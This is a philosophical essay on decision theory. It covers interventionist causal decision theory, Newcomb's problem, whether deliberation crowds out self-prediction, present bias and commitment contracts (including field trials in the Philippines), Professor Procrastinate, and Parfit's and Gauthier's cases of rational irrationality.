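Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, repairs the theory by evaluating each act separately under every causal hypothesis. Writing K for a hypothesis, Cr for the agent's degree of belief and V for the value of an outcome, Schwarz gives the formula as

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(O | do(A) and K) × V(O)],

where the outer sum runs over the hypotheses and the inner sum over the outcomes. The weights on the hypotheses are the agent's degrees of belief before supposing any act. The act therefore cannot count as evidence for one hypothesis over another. In Schwarz's example, both options now give O a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and there is no reason to prefer either.

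The formula comes from an older version of causal decision theory by David Lewis, who weighted hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts. Schwarz noticed that Lewis's version already recommends taking both boxes without mentioning interventions. It treats "the opaque box is empty" and "the opaque box is full" as two hypotheses. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 instead of nothing under the first, and $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 under the second. Schwarz concluded that causal models were useful for stating the hypotheses, but that the "do" in the formula was redundant.

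A conversation with Stern changed Schwarz's mind. In *IDT again*, he explains that the two hypotheses do not fit into orthodox causal models. If a hypothesis says that the box is certainly full, the prediction makes no difference to what is in it, and the usual axioms do not allow an arrow that makes no difference. A modeller who keeps to the axioms seems to need a single hypothesis, in which the disposition, the prediction and the money go together 99 per cent of the time. The theory then recommends taking both boxes only if your decision counts as an intervention. But you should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever you decide. Schwarz concedes that even Stern's theory therefore seems to recommend acting on spurious correlations in Newcomb cases, and he is now more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory.

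Stern does not think that everyone who decides must regard the decision as an intervention. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that agents can reasonably be unsure whether they are intervening, and that there is more than one way of failing to. In Newcomb's problem this uncertainty could matter a great deal. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that you are intervening and you average the two calculations. If you are intervening, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If you are not, taking one is better by $979,000. On average, taking one box is better by

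0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $97,000.

This calculation favours taking both boxes only if you are at least about 99.9 per cent sure that you are intervening. Stern argues that the most natural extension of Glymour and Meek's framework fails for agents who are unsure whether they are intervening, and he generalises his own theory to cover them instead.

Spurious correlations can also return when an agent has evidence about the effects of a choice. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, discusses a case by Nevin Climenhaga in which a burglar will pick one of a thousand houses at random and break down its door. A reliable crystal ball shows you that your front door will be down tomorrow morning. If you kick it down yourself, the broken door is no sign of a burglar, and the probability that he picked your house is only one in a thousand. If you leave it alone, a burglary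 is much more likely. Conditioning on both your intervention and what you saw in the ball therefore gives you a reason to kick down your door, although doing so does nothing to keep the burglar away.

Stern's solution in that paper is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. You suppose that something unconnected with you or the burglar brings the door down, so kicking it has no advantage. He admits that you have learned only that the door will be down, and that for all you know the burglar will be the cause. He defends the supposition by arguing that a genuine choice must be independent of everything the agent has evidence about, as well as causally independent of the other factors in the model.

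In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to secure the same result more directly with a condition he calls Chance Indifference, which says that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance just before the agent settles what to do. With two options, each has a chance of 0.5. The intervention would then have the same chance under H1 as under H2, so carrying it out would not favour H1, and the probability of O would stay at 0.5. The vision in the crystal ball would conflict with this condition, because it makes it more likely that you will kick the door.

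Stern knows that the condition sounds naive. People's character and upbringing often make one option much more likely. If Mara's reasons for accepting the job are so good that anyone who knew her would give odds of nine to one that she will accept, Chance Indifference suggests that she has no genuine choice. Most people would think that she was simply choosing well. Stern says he has nothing against this response, and that it might be turned into a new argument against causal decision theory. The repair therefore shows only what a defender of Glymour and Meek's proposal would have to believe about choice, and many philosophers do not believe it.

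### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

These theories assume that agents can have opinions about how likely they are to take each option. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the probability p is 0.99 × c + 0.01 × (1 − c), where c is how likely you think you are to take one box. Isaac Levi claimed that someone who is still making up her mind cannot have such an opinion. As he put it, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that a model of decision should not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing among.

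One argument for their view starts from the idea that the odds at which a person would bet on something show how strongly she believes it. If you think there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, you should pay up to £6 for a ticket that is worth £10 if it rains. Suppose that on Thursday a friend offers Mara a ticket worth £10 if she accepts the job. Mara can make sure that the ticket wins. If she would rather accept, she should buy it even for £9.90, because she gains 10p by buying it and accepting. If she would much rather refuse, she should not pay even £1 for it, since the prize is too small to change her mind. The price she will pay therefore depends on how much she wants the job and what she stands to gain from the ticket, so it does not reveal a probability that she will accept.

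The other argument is that any probabilities Mara assigned to her own acts would play no part in her decision. She compares what would follow if she accepted with what would follow if she refused. The formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome on the supposition of an act, but not the probability of the act itself. It would make no sense for her to give accepting less weight because she thinks she is unlikely to do it.

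Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in a 2002 paper and concluded that practical deliberation need not rule out self-prediction. James Joyce, the decision theorist, replied that year that the betting argument relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief. Offering someone a bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform it, so the offer can change the belief it was meant to measure. Similarly, a thermometer that heats a small cup of water does not show that the water had no temperature. Joyce's reply seems right. It does not prove that Mara has a degree of belief about what she will do, but it removes the reason for thinking that she could not have one.

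Joyce grants that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying a choice, but he thinks people need them to reach a decision and carry it out, and that such beliefs can make themselves true. Stern reports Joyce's view that people who see themselves as free while they deliberate may expect something of themselves that their past record does not support. Mara's two earlier retreats are evidence that she will refuse, but if she decides to accept, her decision gives her a new and better reason to expect that she will accept. In a related thought from 1929, Frank Ramsey wrote that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event", although other people, or we later, can treat such a volition as a sign of the past.

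In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects Levi and Spohn's thesis outright and defends the rationality of assigning probabilities to one's options while deliberating. The thesis has strange consequences for ordinary planning. On Wednesday, before she thinks seriously about the job offer, Mara may think it 70 per cent likely that she will accept, and so put off renewing her train pass. It would be surprising if she lost this opinion whenever she began to weigh the pay against the commute, and regained it when a phone call interrupted her.

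The probabilities you assign to your own acts can affect which act looks better, as a change to Gallow's boxes shows. Suppose the predictor has put $100 in whichever box she thinks you will not take, and nothing in the other. If you are 80 per cent confident that you will take the left box, you should be 80 per cent confident that the money is in the right one. Causal decision theory then values the left box at $20 and the right at $80. As you become more confident that you will take the right box, its value falls and the left box's value rises. In Gallow's original case, your confidence affected the value of both boxes equally, so it made no difference to the choice.

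Levi and Spohn's position is easier to defend if they mean only that a forecast does not answer the question of what to do. But that is Hieronymi's distinction between predicting and deciding, and it allows Mara to have an opinion about what she will do. A forecast that someone else makes and shows her raises further problems, because she can respond to it.

### The view from inside and the view from outside

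Even if decisions are not really interventions, the comparison seems partly right. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or hire a limousine and driver for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it on the ground that he would then be rich. When we evaluate an option, we consider what might come of it and ignore what would have led the person to choose it. We treat the option as if it had no causes, even though Jack's choice of the bus has an obvious one, since he knows how much money he has and does not want to ruin himself.

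Schwarz explains this habit by asking how one might design a robot. Its processor chooses among motor commands, and its database records what each command is likely to do. For example, one command usually raises the left arm, but presses it against a wall if the robot is standing next to one. The designer has good reason not to record what would have caused the robot to choose a command. A robot with that information might choose a command because it preferred the past that went with it, although it can't influence the past. The robot would then represent its commands as having effects but no causes, even though an engineer with a wiring diagram could see their causes. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed people in roughly this way. He regards the uncaused act as a fiction, but one we may need when we deliberate.

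This accounts for part of what Moran calls the deliberative stance. Mara's history of backing out of moves is one of the causes of what she will do on Friday, but when she asks whether to take the job, she does not treat her acceptance as a sign of what sort of person she has been. Cutting the arrows that lead into the act represents this well.

But the surgery also cuts the arrows from her reasons. If Mara accepts because of the pay, then the pay, or her view of it, is a cause of her accepting, but the graph for do(accepts) has no arrow from it to her accepting. This does no harm when she is only working out what would follow if she accepted. It would be a bad description of how she comes to accept, because an act independent of her reasons would be more like the twitch in Schwarz's example than like a decision.

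For the same reason, the formula fits acts that other people bring about. The expression do(A=a) specifies a variable and its value, but not who sets the variable or how. In Schwarz's medical trial, researchers set it by paying people, who presumably decide to take the substance for the money. If the researchers had secretly put the substance in the participants' tea instead, the calculation of its effect on the disease would have been the same.

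The model still represents Mara and her brother differently when he chooses a letter for her to read. He sets what she reads and has to predict her answer from it, whereas she sets the answer itself. This distinction disappears if he grips her hand and moves the pen to tick the box marked "accept". He can then use the same graph as Mara, and cut the same arrows, to work out what will happen once the box is ticked. The firm is equally likely to find her a desk whether she ticks the box herself or he moves her hand, but she has taken the job only in the first case.

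## Binding one's later self

Mara's brother has to predict how she will answer each letter he could send. On Monday, Mara similarly has to predict what she herself will do on Friday. If she resigns from her job because she expects to lose her nerve, she takes Moran's theoretical stance towards her own choice. It seems odd that she should have to, since she will be the same person on Friday and may learn nothing more about the job by then. Economists and philosophers have tried to explain how people can foresee that they will abandon a plan even if they learn nothing new, and what they should do about it.

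### Why people abandon their plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who plans today how to spread their spending over the years ahead would keep to the plan if they were free to reconsider it and everything turned out as expected. He concluded that they generally would not, because of how they discount the future, or give less weight to later satisfactions. His example is the champagne he will drink next 26 September. If he cares about it only because the date is his birthday, he will care as much in March as in August. But if the weight he gives it depends on how far away it is, the weight will probably grow as the day approaches, and a plan he made in March may no longer seem right.

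In a simplified version of Strotz's model, a person at time τ gives a plan the value

V(τ) = Σ λ(t − τ) × u(t),

where u(t) is the satisfaction the plan provides at time t, and λ is the weight for something that far away. Strotz proved that people who keep reconsidering will always confirm their earlier plans only if each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. If k is 0.9, a person planning in 1956 gives 1958 nine-tenths of the weight of 1957. In 1957 they still do, so they have no reason to change how they divide their money between the two years.

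Strotz suspected that most people are born with a different pattern and overvalue rewards that are close in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a woman who always plans to save for her retirement but, each time she could pay something in, prefers one more small indulgence before she starts. When both rewards are distant, she prefers the larger, later one. As the smaller one gets closer, its value to her rises faster than the larger one's, and her preference reverses.

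A person who fails to notice this pattern becomes what Strotz calls a spendthrift. Someone who notices it can precommit, by removing later options or arranging a penalty for their later self, or plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those they will actually follow. Strotz precommitted in a small way when he had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine and gave up the interest. He took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to add more ropes if he begs them to let him go.

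Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to brothers who control a family estate one after another, each of whom might set up an irrevocable trust to stop the next from spending the money on his own favourites. The economist Thomas Schelling, who named the study of such conflicts "egonomics", also described them as contests between a person's present and later selves. If they are right, Mara on Monday is an outside party to Mara on Friday. But the comparison with the brothers goes too far, because a younger brother need not care why the eldest wanted the money spent his way, whereas on Friday Mara will remember her reasons from Monday and may still think them good.

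### A task that seems worthwhile until the day comes

Economists often use a simple version of this pattern, called present bias, in which people give everything later than today some fixed fraction of its full weight. Suppose a man has a present bias of 0.5 and does not discount the future in any other way. On day 1 he can fill in a tax form, which costs him 6 in effort, and on day 2 he will then get a refund worth 10. On day 0 both lie in the future, so he values filling in the form at

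0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 10 = 2.

Leaving it is worth 0, so he plans to fill it in. On day 1 he feels the effort at its full weight but still halves the refund:

−6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1.

He now prefers to leave the form alone, though he has learned nothing that he did not know the day before.

On day 0 he could sign a contract that makes him pay a penalty P on day 2 if he has not filled in the form. On day 1, not filling it in would then be worth −0.5 × P instead of 0. He will fill it in if −1 is greater than −0.5 × P, so P must be above 2. With a penalty of 3, he does the work, gets the refund and pays no penalty.

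To choose the right penalty, he has to know how biased he will be. Suppose his bias on day 1 will still be 0.5, but he expects it to be 0.55. He then expects to value filling in the form at −6 + 0.55 × 10 = −0.5 and paying a penalty of 1 at −0.55, so he believes that this penalty will be just enough to make him fill in the form.

| On day 1 | Filling in the form | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1 | 0 |
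| Penalty of 1, as he expects it to seem | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| Penalty of 1, as it does seem | −1 | −0.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | −1 | −1.5 |

He leaves the form and pays the penalty. A man unaware of his bias would have expected to value the form at −6 + 10 = 4, so he would have seen no need for a contract and would have lost only the refund. People who partly understand their weakness can therefore end up worse off than people who are unaware of it.

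It may seem that he should simply choose an enormous penalty, since he will never have to pay it. But he might fall ill. If there is a one in ten chance that he will be unable to fill in the form, he values the contract on day 0 at

0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × P),

because he gains 4 if he is well and pays P if he is not. With a penalty of 3 this comes to 1.65, but with a penalty above 36 it is negative. Strotz thought that uncertainty of this kind, about both future tastes and future opportunities, explains why people don't precommit more often. They will also pay to keep their options open.

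### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Peter Hammond distinguished two ways of choosing when one's preferences will change, and the philosopher Edward McClennen added a third. Naive choosers adopt whichever plan looks best now and assume they will follow it. Sophisticated choosers start from the last choice they will face, predict what they will do then, and work backwards, rejecting any plan they would not carry out. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and carry it out because they adopted it. Collins explains in *Sophisticated present bias* that a naive and a sophisticated person can act differently even if they are equally impatient and equally biased. Suppose the tax form itself costs 1, paid on day 0, and no contract is available. The naive man wastes his money on the form, whereas the sophisticated man doesn't buy it because he foresees that he will never fill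 it in.

Sophistication also has disadvantages. Suppose a student wants to watch one episode of a series this evening and then work. She would rather watch none than two, but she knows that after the first episode she will want to watch the second. If she is sophisticated and can't find a way to bind herself, she doesn't turn the television on. If she were resolute, she would watch one episode and then switch the television off. She prefers this to watching none, and would still prefer it after the first episode.

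McClennen agrees with Gauthier that rational people deliberate in the way that best serves their concerns, and that they would therefore drink Kavka's toxin. Many philosophers see this conclusion as a reason to reject the theory.

Michael Bratman defends a more limited kind of resoluteness. He points out that people achieve most complicated things by planning, which would be useless if they reopened every plan whenever their preferences shifted. He thinks people are under rational pressure to keep to a plan if nothing is wrong with it, and that they should consider how they will see the matter once the plan is over. The student will probably regret the second episode, so she should stop after the first. Someone who already has the million and doesn't drink the toxin will have nothing to regret, so this test gives them no reason to drink it. In more recent work, Bratman suggests that the pressure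 may be to change one's present preference rather than to act against it.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that people need to be resolute in most cases of temptation. If you break off from writing an important memo to look at the web, no single extra second will keep you from finishing it, but enough of them will. They argue that you only have to stop soon enough to finish. You don't need to choose the moment beforehand, and if you do, it doesn't matter much whether you stop exactly then. This seems right about the memo, where there are many acceptable moments to stop. It helps less with the student, who has only one, or with Mara, who must answer by Friday.

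A resolute person keeps to a plan by deciding to, without penalties or physical restraints. But a sophisticated person can reply that a resolution made today is just one more fact to consider in predicting what they will do tomorrow. If Mara resolves on Monday to accept the job, then when she considers whether to resign, she still has to judge how far she can rely on that resolution.

### Professor Procrastinate

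The philosopher Holly Smith, then writing as Holly Goldman, described a case in 1978 that raises this problem in ethics, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed it in a 1986 paper. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper he will soon present at a job interview. If she agrees and writes the comments, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but writes nothing, he will get no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will freely put off writing them until it is too late.

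Actualists think she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her over her whole life. Both sides accept that she can write the comments but won't. They disagree about whether her future failure should count when she decides what to do now.

Actualists object that someone who followed the possibilists' instruction to agree would bring about the worst result, however terrible it was. Possibilists answer that Procrastinate has two obligations. She ought, without qualification, to agree and write the comments, and given that she won't write them, she ought to decline. They also object that actualism lets people off too easily, since Procrastinate escapes a duty to help only because she is unreliable.

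A friend who knew Procrastinate well would surely advise her to decline. Actualists take this as evidence that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that good advice is whatever advice produces the best result, even if it is false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what you tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left. This explains the friend's advice well, because the friend can only influence what Procrastinate does. It is less clear what Procrastinate should conclude when she asks herself whether to accept. Christopher Woodard describes a woman with a fear of flying who would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Most people would think it foolish of her to buy one, even though the only person she is advising is herself.

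Actualism also seems to give Procrastinate two obligations that she can't fulfil together. She ought to decline, and she ought to agree and write the comments, since that would be better still. Jackson and Pargetter replied that if she did agree and write them, it would no longer be true that she would fail, so she would not have been obliged to decline. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, objects that this works only if there is a definite fact about what she would do. If her failure is only very likely, it was still very likely even if she does write the comments, so the reason for declining remains. The post's own solution is that nobody can perform a sequence of acts all at once. Procrastinate can now only agree or decline, and she ought to decline, though it would be good if she agreed and then, against expectation, wrote the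 comments.

This reasoning uses a prediction about whether Procrastinate will write the comments if she agrees to. Suppose the first-rate job is worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0, and let q be the probability that she will write them if she agrees. Agreeing is then worth 10 × q and declining 6, so she should agree only if q is above 0.6. The calculation treats her writing the comments as something that may or may not happen, like rain on the day of a picnic.

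The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks that people should not regard their own future actions in this way. His 2015 book *Evidence and Agency* discusses people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, despite evidence that they may well fail. He argues that whether they will do it is up to them, so they should answer that question by considering their reasons for doing it. If those reasons are good enough, they may believe that they will succeed. If they went only by the statistics, they would treat their own action as something that happens to them. On this view, Procrastinate should ask whether to write the comments, and if she decides to, she can agree with a clear conscience.

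The student might not be reassured. He will suffer if she is wrong, and excellent reasons have never made her write anything on time before. A defender of Marušić can allow that her record should affect what she does, for instance by making her start tonight and not at the weekend. But some people's records must be so bad that they should not agree at all.

Goldman distinguished two senses of ability that help to show who these people are. In the first sense, people can do something later if a series of steps leads to it and they will be able to take each step when its time comes. In the second, they can do it later only if they would do it if they wanted to now. Procrastinate can write the comments in the first sense. Whether she can in the second depends on details that the story leaves out. Perhaps she would write them if she seriously resolved to today, and will fail only because she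 won't make the resolution. In that case, if she declines because she predicts failure, she is like Sartre's gambler when he consults his record to avoid deciding. But if no resolution she makes today would last until the weekend, nothing she decides now can settle whether she writes the comments, and she has to treat her failure as a fact, much as her friend does. She should then decline or change the situation, for example by asking the student to sit in her office until she has finished. When the weekend comes, it will still be up to her whether to write, and she will be to blame if she doesn't.

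Marušić's view fits the first version of the story and actualism fits the second. Procrastinate may not know which version she is in, and her best evidence is how her earlier resolutions turned out. People who sign commitment contracts judge themselves in a similar way, and economists have tested how well they do it.

### Trials of commitment contracts

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in an emergency such as a stay in hospital. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so they got nothing in return for the restriction. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, whom they had divided at random into three groups. They offered the account to the first group,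 sent marketers to encourage the second to save more in their ordinary accounts, and left the third alone. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one than other women, as the theory predicts for people who are aware of their bias.

After a year, people in the first group had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than people in the third, a difference equal to about four-fifths of what they had started with. But this estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the researchers could not distinguish the offer's average effect from that of the marketing visits. They had better evidence that the offer made more people save something. People in the first group were 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their balance than those in the third,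 and about 6 points more likely than those in the second.

The account restricted only withdrawals, and clients did not have to add money after the opening deposit. A year later, half of the accounts still held the minimum of 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who had chosen a target amount, six had reached it. The bank also offered to move money into the account automatically, which would have bound clients much more tightly, but only two of the 202 accepted.

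Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2010 on a similar contract for smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed it paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity. Eleven per cent of smokers offered the contract signed it, and those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not. The difference remained in a surprise test after a year. If the offer affected only those who signed, it made about 27 in 100 signers stop smoking. This is a good result for a treatment that costs so little, but most signers either failed or would have stopped anyway.

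John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account at another Philippine bank that bound people to make deposits. Clients agreed to deposit a fixed sum every week and chose their own penalty for failing to. If they fell more than two payments behind, the bank closed the account and returned their savings minus the penalty, which it described as a gift to charity. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the trial, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, 27 per cent of those offered this account opened it, while 42 per cent of a second group opened an account that restricted only withdrawals. Everyone in the trial, including a comparison group, also received an ordinary savings account and a personal savings plan. Offering the account with weekly payments raised average savings by 429 pesos relative to the comparison group, and offering the account that restricted withdrawals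 raised them by 148 pesos.

These averages include many failures. Fifty-five per cent of the clients with weekly payments defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen, between $3.50 and $7. Of the clients with the other account, 79 per cent never made a second deposit. John attributes the defaults to people underestimating their difficulties with self-control and choosing penalties that were too small, like the man who thought a penalty of 1 would be enough. In the published version of *When Commitment Fails*, clients who showed more awareness of their present bias were less likely to open the account, chose larger penalties if they did, and defaulted less often. This pattern supports his explanation, though some clients may have chosen sensible penalties and then had bad luck.

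According to Innovations for Poverty Action, John also reviewed other trials of commitment contracts and found that often more than half of the people who signed did not follow through. These people had thought about their weakness enough to accept a contract, yet many still expected too much of themselves. A person who relies on a resolution alone has reason to be at least as cautious.

Carrera and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who sign such contracts know that they need them, by offering people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. Many people accepted each kind, and those who accepted a contract to go more were more likely than others to accept one to go less. Standard models of present bias can't explain why anyone would want both, since someone who fears that they will exercise too little has no reason to bind themselves to exercise even less.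 Some people may have misunderstood what they were signing, or found it awkward to refuse. The finding weakens the case for treating a signature as evidence of self-knowledge. It casts less doubt on the results of Ashraf and colleagues, who also found that survey answers predicted which women would open an account, but some of their 202 clients may also have signed out of confusion or awkwardness.

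### How far a contract can guarantee an action

A penalty makes an action more likely but does not usually guarantee it. With a penalty of P, the man with the tax form will fill it in as long as the effort is less than 5 + 0.5 × P. A penalty of 3 is enough for effort up to 6.5. If a headache raises the effort to 7, he will leave the form and take the penalty. He could choose a larger penalty to allow for headaches, but then he would lose more if he could not fill in the form at all. To guarantee that he fills it in, he would need a penalty that outweighed anything that might happen on day 1, and he would have to be sure of being able to do the work.

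Mara's resignation has a similar effect. On Friday she will weigh the commute against being unemployed, and will probably accept the job. If she does, she will have made a decision, partly for a reason she created on Monday. She could still refuse, for example if another firm made her a better offer on Thursday.

People can do better than this by removing an option altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts giving a later self incentives to cooperate with using force, which takes away its power to do anything else. It cites Jon Elster's discussion of Odysseus as the famous example of force. The locked savings accounts used a mild form of force. The lock could keep money in the account but could not make clients pay money in, which many failed to do. Ashraf and colleagues noted that a client with a target amount could get round the lock by borrowing the missing sum from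 a friend for five minutes, showing that they had reached the target, and withdrawing everything. They found no sign that anyone had done this.

Odysseus's ropes come much closer to a guarantee, since they hold him on the ship whatever he wants when he hears the song. But they do so by preventing him from acting on his later decision. He decided beforehand to stay with the ship, and when the Sirens sing he decides to leave it. He also has to rely on his crew to refuse when he orders them to untie him.

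## Choosing what kind of agent to be versus choosing what to do

If Odysseus could have made himself a man the song did not tempt, he would have needed no ropes, because he would have decided to stay on the ship. Mara might spend the week trying to become bolder, so that on Friday she accepts without the threat of a penalty. People who change themselves like this acquire a new disposition, a standing tendency to choose a certain way in a certain kind of situation. If accepting is a good idea, boldness will still look useful to Mara on Friday. But philosophers have described cases in which the best disposition to have leads to an act that looks like a mistake when the time comes.

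### The desert, the robber and the predictor

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver nearby and offers her a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until he gets there. When he lies, his blushes or tone of voice always give him away. He also never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert.

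He can't simply decide in the desert to pay, Parfit argues, because he knows he will not do it. As in the toxin puzzle, he has an excellent reason to intend to pay, but that reason will be gone by the time he has to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on the case. The driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy, the fare is $1,000, and dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Suppose that every traveller promises to pay and the driver takes only those she judges sincere. A traveller who really will pay can expect

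0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990,

and one who won't can expect

0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

Being someone who pays is therefore worth $979,010 more than being someone who doesn't, but every traveller who reaches the city would be $1,000 better off not paying.

Parfit named another case after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and so wants him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony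 and asks for more. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber can only flee, and he has less reason to kill a witness who is too confused to note his number plate.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if you learn early enough, say a week ahead, that the predictor is going to study you. Changing yourself before then will change what she foresees, and so whether she puts the million in the opaque box. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, even a causal decision theorist should pay up to $979,000 for a binding commitment to take one box. Once she has filled the box, the same theorist would pay almost $1,000 to get out of the commitment.

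In all these cases one can ask which act to choose when the moment comes, which disposition to acquire beforehand, and which kind of agent a designer should build. The last two questions can have different answers. Suppose the driver judges travellers by records of how they behaved years ago. A traveller already in the desert gains nothing by becoming someone who pays, but a designer who had foreseen the journey would have had good reason to build a traveller who pays.

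### From the disposition to the act

One argument for paying in the city starts from the value of being someone who pays.

1. It is rational for the traveller to make himself someone who will pay.
2. If it is rational to give oneself a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational for him to pay.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise. Acquiring a disposition is itself something he can do, and it will probably save his life. The second premise is disputed. David Gauthier, who thought that a rational agent would drink Kavka's toxin, defended a version of it. Parfit (2001) explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier held that rational people should aim to have dispositions that benefit them, and that an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition.

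Gauthier defended this view partly by arguing that people who accept it should do better, because someone who thinks that paying would be irrational may be unable to intend to pay without drugs or hypnosis, while someone who thinks it rational can simply decide to. He also argued that anyone who adopts a policy, such as threatening nuclear retaliation, can't consistently reject the acts that the policy requires. And he faulted ordinary theories of self-interest for allowing people to be worse off because they are rational.

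Parfit agrees that the father should take the drug, but he denies that what the father does next is rational. On the drug, the father beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. Gauthier replies that these acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber sees the father take the drug and knows what it does. The beatings and the burning now achieve nothing, but they still come from a state that the father had every reason to put himself in, a combination Parfit calls rational irrationality.

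Gauthier's supporters might reply that the drug destroys the man's ability to decide, and that the premise should cover only dispositions that leave this ability intact. Another of Parfit's cases avoids this objection. Two people share an island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and makes the other work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim makes himself someone who ignores threats, which should end his slavery because threatening him is now pointless. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The victim knows that the bomber always carries out his threats. He is sane, and he had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, but it would be absurd for him to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

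Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the victim to refuse. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if people have reason to believe, when they act, that acquiring it made their lives go better. Parfit replied by supposing that ignoring threats had once saved the victim's life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The disposition has then been worth having overall, but acting on it now is still absurd.

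Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be in the agent's interests at the time of acting. The victim could then rationally give up the coconut, but the traveller could also rationally keep his money, because once he is in the city, being trustworthy no longer benefits him unless he expects to need another lift. Parfit makes the same point about any promise that a person could break quickly and in secret.

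Gauthier's view also gains no support from the fact that people who believe it may do better. Parfit imagines a demon who rewards the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. The reward would be a good reason to acquire the belief, but it would not be evidence that the belief is true. As for policies, the traveller's disposition to pay protects him, and the payment is only an unwelcome side-effect of having it. He can welcome the disposition and still think the payment a mistake.

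These objections seem decisive against the second premise as a general rule, but they do not show that the traveller should keep his money. He might owe it to the driver, and Parfit allows that there may be other reasons to think it rational to keep promises when doing so is worse for us.

### Why the rational are not rich

Two-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and one-boxers with $1 million, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money there was. The riches, he writes, "were reserved for the irrational". He says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, using that word so that nobody will think the choice causes the reward.

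Being irrational can benefit a person. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post about Parfit and Gauthier, describes a hypothetical demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rationality is above some minimum. People within the demon's reach would be better off reasoning badly, but their reasoning would still be bad.

Lewis admitted that his answer would not move a determined one-boxer. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on she will leave a million only for people who make whichever choice evidential decision theory counts as irrational. If they believe her, making that choice becomes strong evidence that they will get the million, so evidential decision theory now counts it as rational. She therefore cannot keep her promise to people who believe it. She can enrich people who defy evidential decision theory only by surprise, though she can openly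 enrich those who defy causal decision theory. So one-boxers can consistently keep treating the millions as evidence for their view, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe complains that it is unfair to compare her winnings with those of Erica, a one-boxer, because Erica had more money in front of her. She reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. This version is awkward for evidential decision theorists too. Once they can see what is in the boxes, taking both is better news than taking one, so they take both. The predictor foresees this, so they usually find only the $1,000.

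### Deciding as if choosing the procedure's output

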